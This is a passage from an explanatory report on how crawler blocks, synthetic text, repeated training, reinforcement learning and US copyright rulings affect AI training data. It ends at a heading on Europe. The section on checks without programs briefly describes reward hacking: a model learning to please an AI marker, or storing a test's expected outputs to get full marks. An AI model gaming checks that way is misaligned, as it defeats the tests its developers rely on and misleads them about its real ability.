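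But convergence slows when more than half of each batch is generated. Below half, the estimated average improves at about the same rate as with only real data. If nine tenths of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes roughly 32 times as much data, instead of twice as much.

If reputable news sites block crawlers and sites full of machine-written articles allow them, the human-written share of each new crawl falls. A developer can partly offset this by relying on sites it trusts and on pages from before chatbots became common.

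Developers now use so much synthetic text that *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) goes too far in its general warning that even a small proportion can cause collapse. It is more useful to ask whether a stable source outside the loop of models learning from models anchors the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that its teacher learns only from stable sources. A developer's existing archive of human text is such a source, and it doesn't need to grow every year to remain one.

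### Why rewriting can't add a fact

Avoiding collapse only preserves what the original text contained. The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, explains why rewriting can't go further. Let X be the facts about the world, D the text that a developer has, and Z the model trained on it. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I(X; D) measures how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about X. Training can lose information about the world but can't add any. Rewriting is just another step between D and Z, as long as D includes everything the teacher learned as well as the seed text. A fact missing from both can appear in the output only as a guess. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares this to enlarging a photograph, which gives more pixels but no more detail.

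Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, show how a developer can get around the limit by bringing in a signal S from outside:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information that the signal adds to the text. The signal could come from a proof checker, software tests or a fixed teacher that has information the student lacks. A model's assessment of its own work doesn't count as such a signal. Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether replies met users' requirements, without telling it what the requirements were. Each time they retrained it on its own judgments, it became stricter, until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies hadn't changed.

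The inequality limits what a model could possibly learn from a text, but real models learn much less than that, so faithful rewrites can help them learn more. For example, if a web page gives a bridge's opening date only in a table, a rewriter can also put the date in a sentence and in the answer to a question. In Yu and Xiong's experiments, faithful rewrites substituted for 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct human text as repetition did.

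A more basic objection to using the inequality against synthetic text is that it ignores limits on computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned from the rules alone to play board games better than any human. In the usual theory, the rules already contain everything AlphaZero learned, because someone with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from them. Nobody has unlimited computing power, so the strategies were new in any practical sense. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and by that measure computation can create information.

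### An exercise, a mill fire and an election

Computation can replace some, but not all, human text. To teach a model that 4,817 times 3,926 is 18,911,542, a developer doesn't need to find a page with the answer, because a calculator can provide it. A program can produce a billion similar exercises with correct answers, and for harder mathematics, a proof checker takes the place of the calculator. A model still needs human text at the start to learn what multiplication and proofs are, but countless old textbooks and web pages explain that, so a publisher that withdraws its textbooks this year has almost no effect.

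Suppose that in 1954 a small-town newspaper reported a fire at the local mill and named the night watchman who raised the alarm. His name can't be worked out by calculation. If a developer has the article, a small model can rewrite it in a dozen versions, and the next model trained on them has a good chance of learning the name. If the developer has only a teacher model that once trained on the article, that model may fail to reproduce the name or may produce a false one, because models tend to lose details that appeared once in trillions of tokens. If the only copy is on microfilm in the town library, no crawler has collected it, and the archive's owner can still withhold the name even though the news is more than seventy years old.

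A teacher model trained before yesterday's election can't reliably report who won. If the two candidates were level in the polls, the winner's name is one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, and nothing written before the vote contains it. The teacher could write a thousand fluent reports of the result, but if it picked the winner at random each time, about half would be wrong. A larger teacher or more computing power wouldn't help, because someone has to count the votes and publish the total.

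Synthetic text about new events therefore always depends on new reports, but very little text can be enough. A teacher model can turn one correct report into a hundred. Pleias added only 130 documents to SYNTH's seeds to cover recent events, AI research newer than its copy of Wikipedia, and information about the models themselves. Developers also have hundreds of reports to choose from for a national election, though not for most local news.

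### Text already collected and text still to come

A new block on access can only keep developers from getting future articles and old ones they don't already have. Its effect therefore depends on whether the text they have already stored is enough.

Text generated by existing models would be a poor replacement for the original human text, because the models store too little of it. *It's All Training* cites an estimate that a language model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 32 gigabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens it might have trained on take up about 60,000 gigabytes at four bytes each. Text compresses well, and a model can learn a general rule without memorising every example of it, but most of the individual details can't fit.

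Stored crawls probably contain enough human text to teach models grammar, reasoning, history and established science for a long time, especially if developers rewrite it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the public web holds several times as much distinct, usable text as the largest disclosed training sets. Even a new developer can get many years of pages from Common Crawl, although it won't have the private crawls of an older company like OpenAI.

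That conclusion goes beyond what anyone has tested. The most direct evidence comes from Yu and Xiong, whose largest experiment used 4 billion tokens of human text. A frontier developer with 15 trillion tokens has nearly 4,000 times as much, and its models are far larger than the 2-billion-parameter model Yu and Xiong used. Rewriting might help less at that scale, for example because a large model already learns most of a page after training on it once or twice.

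Stored text also goes out of date. A model trained only on pages from before 2024 would lack the result of that year's American presidential election, however many times a teacher model rewrote those pages. It would also lack later court rulings, drug warnings and changes to programming tools. The gap grows every year, so a block that barely affects a developer in its first month could matter a good deal after ten years. Even then, most of what the model lacked would be recent facts, and it could still have learned to write, reason and program from the older text.

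## What else can stand in for new human text?

Besides generating synthetic text, developers can make up for missing text by training more thoroughly on what they have, having a model practise on problems that a program can mark, or collecting material that publishers don't own. Which of these helps depends on whether the missing text would have contributed volume, a skill or a particular fact.

### Training on the same text again

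Repeating existing text is the simplest substitute. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on limited amounts of text. One of the largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

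From these runs, the researchers fitted a formula for how much fresh text would do as much good as the repeated text:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Developers can train on the same text more than once. By one formula, four passes are worth about as much as a single pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Developers can also fill out their training data with computer code. Adding Python was worth up to a doubling of the number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

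The formula is too generous to heavy repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text, which the formula rules out. But the second pass held up well, at 87% to 102% of the value of fresh text. They also estimated how many passes it takes before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

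passes ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives about ten passes. This is a long extrapolation, because the formula is based on models with at most 361 million parameters. With the amount of distinct text fixed, larger models also did best with fewer passes. For a billion distinct tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

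A developer that respects opt-outs is far from these limits. If it loses 8% of a 15-trillion-token training set, it can restore the volume by training twice on about 9% of the remaining pages. If the second pass is worth 87% as much as fresh text, the shortfall is about 1% of the original training set. The model would still lack any fact that appeared only on the missing pages.

### Using more compute on less text

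In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied what a developer should do with limited text and unlimited computing power. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, their models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training pages and got worse at predicting new ones.

Stronger weight decay prevented this. Weight decay shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual passages. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

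Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the ordinary method would have done with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raises the figure to 5.17. Ensembles take more computation to use because every model has to process every request, but they trained one small model partly on the output of an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the improvement.

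The gain was larger in mathematics. Kim and colleagues started from an existing Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained an ensemble of eight on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but they had tuned the training settings only for the smaller set. Smaller batches and repeated passes had already raised a single model's average from 30.6% to 35.8%, so the ensemble accounts for only part of the saving.

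In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model for up to 960 passes over just 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model every two passes, trained each later copy partly to match the one before it, and combined the copies' predictions. The combined predictions were as good as those from ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text. A plain ensemble of eight models had already matched ordinary training on about 10 times as much.

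Some researchers have changed what the model predicts. A diffusion language model learns by filling in words hidden at random, instead of predicting the next word. Each pass hides different words, so one page provides many exercises. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, for diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model was trained for 500 passes and the best ordinary model for 50. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model trained for the equivalent of about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python overtook an ordinary model trained in the same way.

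Much of diffusion's advantage disappears when the ordinary model has better settings. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the two were about equal. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to hiding words at random, which can also be done with ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text. Diffusion is a poor choice when text is plentiful, since earlier studies found that it can need 16 times as much compute in a single pass over the text.

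These methods are of little use to a frontier developer today. Kim and colleagues' largest models had seven parameters for every token of text, while the usual rule is one parameter for every 20 tokens. At their ratio, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would need a model with about 100 trillion parameters. The methods make more sense for narrow subjects with little good text, or if computing power someday far outgrows the supply of text.

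Xu and colleagues also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. In the Chinchilla formula, a shortage raises the loss equally at every model size. The formula's estimate that an 8% cut in text raises the loss by about 0.1% could therefore be too low for the largest models, although Xu and colleagues tested much more severe shortages.

### Practising on problems with known answers

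A model can also improve without imitating text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely.

Suppose the task is to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The model writes eight solutions, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The checker compares each answer with the correct one, 24, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two answers match, the average score is 0.25.

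DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a method that rewards attempts for doing well relative to others at the same task, as *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* explains. In its standard form, the method gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the parameters, making every token in the right solutions slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less probable. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as factoring the number first, become more common.

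A coding task works the same way, except that the checker runs the program. If the task is to remove duplicates from a list without changing the order, one test might supply 3, 1, 3, 2 and require 3, 1, 2.

In the mathematics example, people write only one short question and the number 24. If each of the eight solutions is 5,000 tokens long, the model generates 40,000 tokens of training material from fewer than 20 tokens of human writing. A newspaper archive is of little use for this kind of training. The developer needs a large supply of problems that have reliable checkers and are the right difficulty. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

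For the same reason, the method can't replace pretraining. A model that has never read any mathematics would almost never get a right answer to reinforce. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) supports this with a simplified theory of training, in which pretraining should get the largest share of compute, and better pretraining makes it worth using a larger share of the rest for reinforcement learning. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million.

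### How much compute developers give it

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute, but the share for reinforcement learning has clearly grown. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the amount was "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. DeepSeek later spent the equivalent of more than 10% of its pretraining cost on post-training for V3.2, according to the technical summary *DeepSeek V4*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pretraining the underlying model, as Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports. Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80% of the compute for training frontier models, far above DeepSeek's figure. Too few developers have disclosed figures to establish a typical share.

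Cost also isn't directly proportional to compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides reinforcement learning post-training into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. Generating text leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, so the same number of operations takes more chip time.

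Developers still want more text. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice the 14.8 trillion it used for V3, and also trained them with reinforcement learning.

### Where no program can mark the answer

OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained heavily in this way, improved most in subjects where answers can be checked, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Short stories have no such check, and neither do history essays, because two good historians may disagree about the same essay.

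A developer can have another model mark essays against a list of criteria, but the model in training then learns to write whatever gets high marks, including essays that get them by mistake. Even automatic tests can reward bad answers. If the tests for the duplicate-removing program use only three lists, a model could get full marks by storing the three expected outputs. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, and found that such reward hacking was a leading concern.

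Reinforcement learning also provides a sparse training signal. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, but in reinforcement learning a 5,000-token solution may be marked only once, as right or wrong. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes this inefficiency as a serious obstacle to further progress. Epoch AI replies that the evidence on scaling reinforcement learning is thin, and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since o1. Both could be right, since a method can start out very inefficient and improve quickly.

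Reinforcement learning does not supply missing facts either. It can teach a model to search for them, but someone still has to publish them where the model can find them.

### Conversations, experts and recordings

Chatbot users supply a great deal of text that no publisher owns. If 100 million people each typed 100 words a day, they would produce nearly 5 trillion tokens a year, about a third of a 15-trillion-token training run. Much of it would be repetitive or private, and some would be articles that users had pasted in. The text is probably most useful for showing what people want and where a model fails. When a programmer reports that a model's suggested fix produced a new error, the developer learns something that the model's answer didn't contain. Companies that already have many users benefit most from this source, and some users refuse to let developers train on their conversations.

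Developers also pay experts to write. At an assumed ten cents a word, commissioning enough text to replace 8% of a 15-trillion-token run would cost about $90 billion, so no developer will replace lost web pages this way. Paying experts makes more sense for material that is very useful in small amounts, such as difficult chemistry problems with worked solutions. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

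Much of this work goes into simulated environments, which are programs that imitate a workplace or a computer system. One might contain a copy of a company's sales software and 500 invented customers. The model might have to find every contract that ends in March and prepare a report, which a checker then compares with the database. Barber and Denain found that developers began with mathematics and coding and were moving into office work like this. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At an assumed $1,000 for each task and its checker, $1 billion would buy a million tasks. Publishers have no claim on these environments, but a model learns nothing about real events from invented customers.

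Recordings can supply information about real events. Kandpal and colleagues' openly licensed collection already includes video transcripts, and many lectures and practical demonstrations have no written equivalent. If a town posts recordings of its council meetings, a model trained on the transcripts could learn that the council voted to close the library, even if the local paper blocks every crawler. The transcripts wouldn't include what a reporter learned by phoning the librarian afterwards.

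Speech is a slow way to accumulate text, though. At 150 words a minute, an hour contains about 12,000 tokens, so replacing 1.2 trillion tokens would take 100 million hours. Recordings also have owners, so a developer that switches from newspapers to podcasts replaces one group of rights holders with another, which may not have objected yet.

### Progress while publishers were blocking

The past three years provide a rough test of whether these substitutes are enough. Websites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023, and most leading British and American news sites have since done the same. If the lost text had been essential, the best models should have stopped improving or improved much more slowly.

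The best AI models have improved faster since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI tracks progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extending the newer trend gives about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. The best score that month was 174, at the top of that range, according to Epoch data displayed by Globaia.

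In Longpre and colleagues' 2024 audit, site owners blocked OpenAI far more than Google or Anthropic. Yet OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models that set a new record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, so the blocks evidently didn't stop it from leading. This comparison is crude, though, because the fame that attracted the blocks also brought OpenAI users, money and licensing deals, which may have offset any harm the blocks did.

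The record is therefore evidence against the claim that blocking, as publishers practised it, would halt frontier progress. We can't tell from it how fast models would have improved with open access, because too much else changed at the same time. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration coincided with reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, and Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit the major gains of late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning. These gains could have hidden a loss from missing text.

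If open access had increased the best score's growth from 14 to 15 points a year, the score would have been about 2 points higher by November 2026. The prediction interval for that month is nearly 10 points wide, so nobody could detect that difference from the trend.

The blocks may also have been too recent and too incomplete to test what happens when developers lose the text. Developers kept their earlier crawls and could still find copies of many blocked articles on other sites. If the original text had been freely available, they might have spent some of what they put into rewriting pages, buying licences and commissioning tasks on larger training runs. The index includes only the scores they reached after turning to these substitutes.

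## What have courts decided, and what could they order?

Unlike a crawler block, a court order can restrict text that developers already hold. American judges have disagreed about when training on copyrighted text is lawful. In June 2025, two judges in San Francisco ruled that training large language models on books was fair use, although one of them thought better-prepared authors would often win. In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training found against the developer, but that developer's product was a legal search engine, not a chatbot. At the start of November 2026, the newspapers' case against OpenAI was still undecided.

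### The four factors

Training requires copying, and American law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to copy. A developer without permission therefore needs a defense, usually fair use. The judge weighs four factors:

1. The purpose of the use. A transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.
2. The nature of the original work. A novel gets more protection than a list of snowfall totals.
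3. The amount copied, compared with what the purpose required.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value, including markets the owner could plausibly enter.

In 2015, the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Google Books was lawful. Google had scanned millions of whole books, but it used them for a new purpose, search, and showed readers only short snippets that couldn't replace the books.

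The factors have no fixed weights. In the legal search case, the trial judge treated the fourth factor as the most important, followed by the first, according to the law firm Klehr Harrison. The table shows which side each factor favored in the three main rulings on AI training.

| Factor | Ross (trial court) | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Developer |
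| Nature of the work | Developer | Owner | Owner |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Fair |

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. It already had about ten million opinions, which nobody can copyright, but it had to train its program to recognize which passages answer a question well.

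The appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), describes how Ross trained its legal search tool. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labeled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and with the judicial opinions that the headnotes summarize, and found that Ross had copied 2,243 of the headnotes.

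Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to deserve copyright and that training on them was fair. Bibas rejected both arguments in February 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. It never showed the headnotes to users, but its fair use defense still failed because the training served a product with the same purpose as Westlaw. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

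Bibas also found that Ross had caused market harm in two ways, by competing with Westlaw's research service and by damaging a potential market for headnotes as training data. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that Ross lost on the potential market because it hadn't produced enough evidence that no such market could exist. Rights holders in other cases would like judges to adopt the same approach, because under it any unpaid training could count as harm to a licensing market.

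The ruling is less useful to copyright owners suing a chatbot's developer. Ross's program generated no text, its headnotes were relatively uncreative, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than ChatGPT competes with any single novel, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) pointed out before the decision. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but not those in New York or California, where owners have brought most of the large cases.

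Lawyers disagree about how widely the reasoning will apply. Madigan, writing for a rights holders' group, argues the position in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which has filed a brief supporting OpenAI, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that nobody can own the wording of an idea when there are only a few ways to express it. Ross reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

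### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic over two collections of books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from sites such as Library Genesis. It had also bought millions of print books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper.

Judge William Alsup considered each use separately in June 2025. He found that training was fair use, and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. They complained that it would produce competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well leads to more books.

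He also approved the scanning, because Anthropic had paid for each book and replaced the paper copy with a digital file that it didn't share outside the company. But he ruled that downloading pirated copies of books Anthropic could have bought, to build a permanent library, wasn't fair use, even if the company later used some of them for training.

That left Anthropic facing a trial over damages for the pirated library. It settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to destroy any models. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training.

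Under Alsup's ruling, developers can lawfully buy and scan books whose copyright owners refuse to license the text, and the owners can't refuse the sale. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 and the average book has 100,000 words, a million books would provide about 130 billion tokens for $20 million. That $20 is less than 1% of what Anthropic paid per book to settle claims over pirated copies.

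By the same reasoning, a developer could buy old newspapers on paper or microfilm and scan them. Online articles are harder to get this way because subscriptions come with terms of service. A developer that subscribed to the *Times* and copied its website for training could be sued for breach of contract, even if the training was fair use. Alsup's ruling is also only a trial court decision, and no appeals court reviewed it because the case settled.

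### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in the same court. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments and that his decision didn't make Meta's training lawful in general.

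Chhabria considered three ways training might harm the market for a book. First, a model could reproduce the book, but Llama couldn't produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' works. Second, the authors could lose licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because a developer owes a fee only if its use isn't fair, so the loss of the fee can't make the use unfair. Alsup had likewise held that authors have no right to the market for training licences, whereas Bibas had counted harm to that market.

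The third possibility was market dilution, in which AI output harms a work's market by flooding it with competing works, even if none copies the original. For example, a model trained on thousands of romance novels might let one person publish a hundred new ones in a week. Readers have limited money and time, so some would buy fewer novels by human writers. Chhabria thought this argument would often win, but the authors had barely raised it and had no evidence of lost sales.

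The theory has some difficulties. Copyright has traditionally protected authors from copying, not from competition, and a human novelist who learns from a hundred romances owes their authors nothing. Chhabria thought the comparison between a novelist and a model failed because a person can't produce millions of competing works. Plaintiffs would also find it hard to show how many sales they lost because their books were in the training data, since a model trained on other novels could probably produce just as many competing books.

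News publishers now use the theory in their case against OpenAI. They quote Chhabria's suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable to this kind of competition. Using OpenAI's public prices, they calculate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. PPC Land reports that they also point to a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-generated publications posing as local newsrooms and hobby sites.

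### New York Times v. OpenAI

The plaintiffs in the news case are the *Times*, eight newspapers including the *Chicago Tribune*, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, and The Intercept. On 4 September 2026, the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts aren't in dispute.

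The publishers allege copying at five stages. Four are public: acquisition, when a developer collects articles; training; grounding, or retrieval; and output, when a chatbot's answer repeats an article. The fifth is redacted in the public version of the filing. For now, the publishers are pursuing the grounding and output claims only against Microsoft, because Stein must first decide a request for sanctions against OpenAI.

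The plaintiffs are suing over more than 10.8 million works but are asking Judge Stein to find copying without a trial for only some of them. The *Times* and the eight newspapers limit that request to articles that closely match a copy in the defendants' data. To qualify, at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A jury would decide whether the remaining works were copied.

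#### How often ChatGPT repeats articles

OpenAI argues that its models almost never reproduce the articles. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) describes several tests.

| Test | Run by | Text reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million real conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim passages |
| Over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles | OpenAI's expert | None |
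| Over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | 2.3% of their content on average |
| Over 250 million prompts, some to models not open to the public | Publishers' experts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and under 4.4% of each on average |

The publishers' experts found similarly low rates in real conversations, and the longest passages identified were 29 and 43 words long. OpenAI compares the 4.4% with the Google Books case, where the plaintiffs lost although they had extracted 16% of a book.

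These results help OpenAI show that people don't use ChatGPT to read old articles for free. They are weaker evidence of how much of the articles the models have stored, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Even at the low rate of 24 passages in 20 million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The publishers' main claim also doesn't depend on output, since OpenAI would have copied the articles to train on them even if ChatGPT never repeated a word.

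#### Old articles and present readers

More than 95% of the *Times* articles at issue were published before OpenAI was founded in 2015. OpenAI argues that nobody cancels a subscription because a chatbot can describe events from 1976. It also notes that many of the works, such as a list of sports results from July 1941, have little or no copyright protection.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist hired by OpenAI, compared individual users' behavior and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not affect their visits to the publishers' sites. The *Times* passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its revenue has grown. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% that year, but in August 2026 the company wrote down the value of its health business by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell.

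The publishers reply that OpenAI has to prove there is no harm, because fair use is its defense. Microsoft's records show that users of its Copilot chatbot click through to the publishers' sites less often than users of its Bing search engine, though the numbers are redacted in the public filing. The publishers also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles web traffic, showing that in June 2025 OpenAI collected about 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 18 for Google.

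Neither set of evidence isolates the effect of training. Goldfarb's comparison would miss readers lost to websites of machine-written news, because people can visit those sites without using ChatGPT. The click-through figures mostly concern retrieval, which a chatbot could do just as well even if its model had never trained on a newspaper. A newspaper's growing revenue also doesn't show what it would have earned without AI.

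#### What Stein might decide

Judge Stein has to follow the appeals court's Google Books decision, which held that losing a sale because a snippet revealed a fact doesn't count as harm. This is a problem for the publishers, since facts are much of what readers want from news. Stein has already dismissed a claim that ChatGPT infringed articles by summarizing the facts in them. But in the authors' case he allowed a claim over a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* to proceed, because a novelist invents the plot and can own it.

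He could also treat training and retrieval differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, thinks training was probably fair but fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). OpenAI defends retrieval as a way of finding facts. It also argues that publishers gave implied permission until they blocked its browsing crawler in their robots.txt files, which the *Times* took nearly a year to do.

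Another dispute is over how OpenAI got the articles. The court unsealed material about paywalls in September 2026, and Davies and Guaglione (2026) reported in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* that the material could strengthen publishers' position in licensing talks. If Stein follows Alsup in judging acquisition separately from training, OpenAI could win on training and still owe damages for how it collected the text.

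The Trump administration has backed OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case (Associated Press, 2026). Each side filed its reply to the other's motion in October 2026, and Rijo reported on 2 November that Stein had not yet ruled. The losing side will almost certainly appeal, so a final answer could take years.

### What an American court could order

If a developer loses, the court can award money, forbid further copying or order the destruction of infringing material.

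A copyright owner can claim either its actual losses plus the developer's profits from the infringement, or statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. Owners usually qualify for them only if they registered the work before the infringement began. The publishers want Stein to count each article as a work. If he instead counted each issue of a newspaper, an edition with 200 articles would bring one award instead of 200.

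The publishers also claim that OpenAI broke a separate law by removing copyright notices when it extracted text from web pages. Damages under that law start at $2,500 per violation, whether or not the copyright was registered. OpenAI replies that its software removed everything except ordinary prose, and that nobody was trying to hide where the text came from.

An injunction could forbid a developer from training on a copyright owner's text, or from offering a model already trained on it. To get one from an American court, the owner has to show that it faces irreparable harm, that money wouldn't be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardship between the two sides favors an order, and that the order wouldn't damage the public interest. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models, so the public interest test makes it hard to get ChatGPT withdrawn. A judge could instead let the developer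 keep using its model if it pays a royalty.

Copyright law also lets a court order the destruction of unlawful copies and of the articles used to make them, such as printing plates. An order to delete a dataset is easier to justify than an order to destroy a model, and Anthropic agreed to delete data in its settlement. To order a model destroyed, a judge would probably have to decide that it contains copies of the plaintiffs' works or is a device for making them. The extraction tests are relevant to that decision, because a model looks less like a copy of an archive if experts can recover only a few percent of a few articles from it. There is a precedent in consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission used in 2021 to make the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures.

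As a middle course, a judge could order the developer to remove the plaintiffs' text before training its next model. This would have roughly the same effect on the training data as a perfectly enforced opt-out, and would leave current models in use.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

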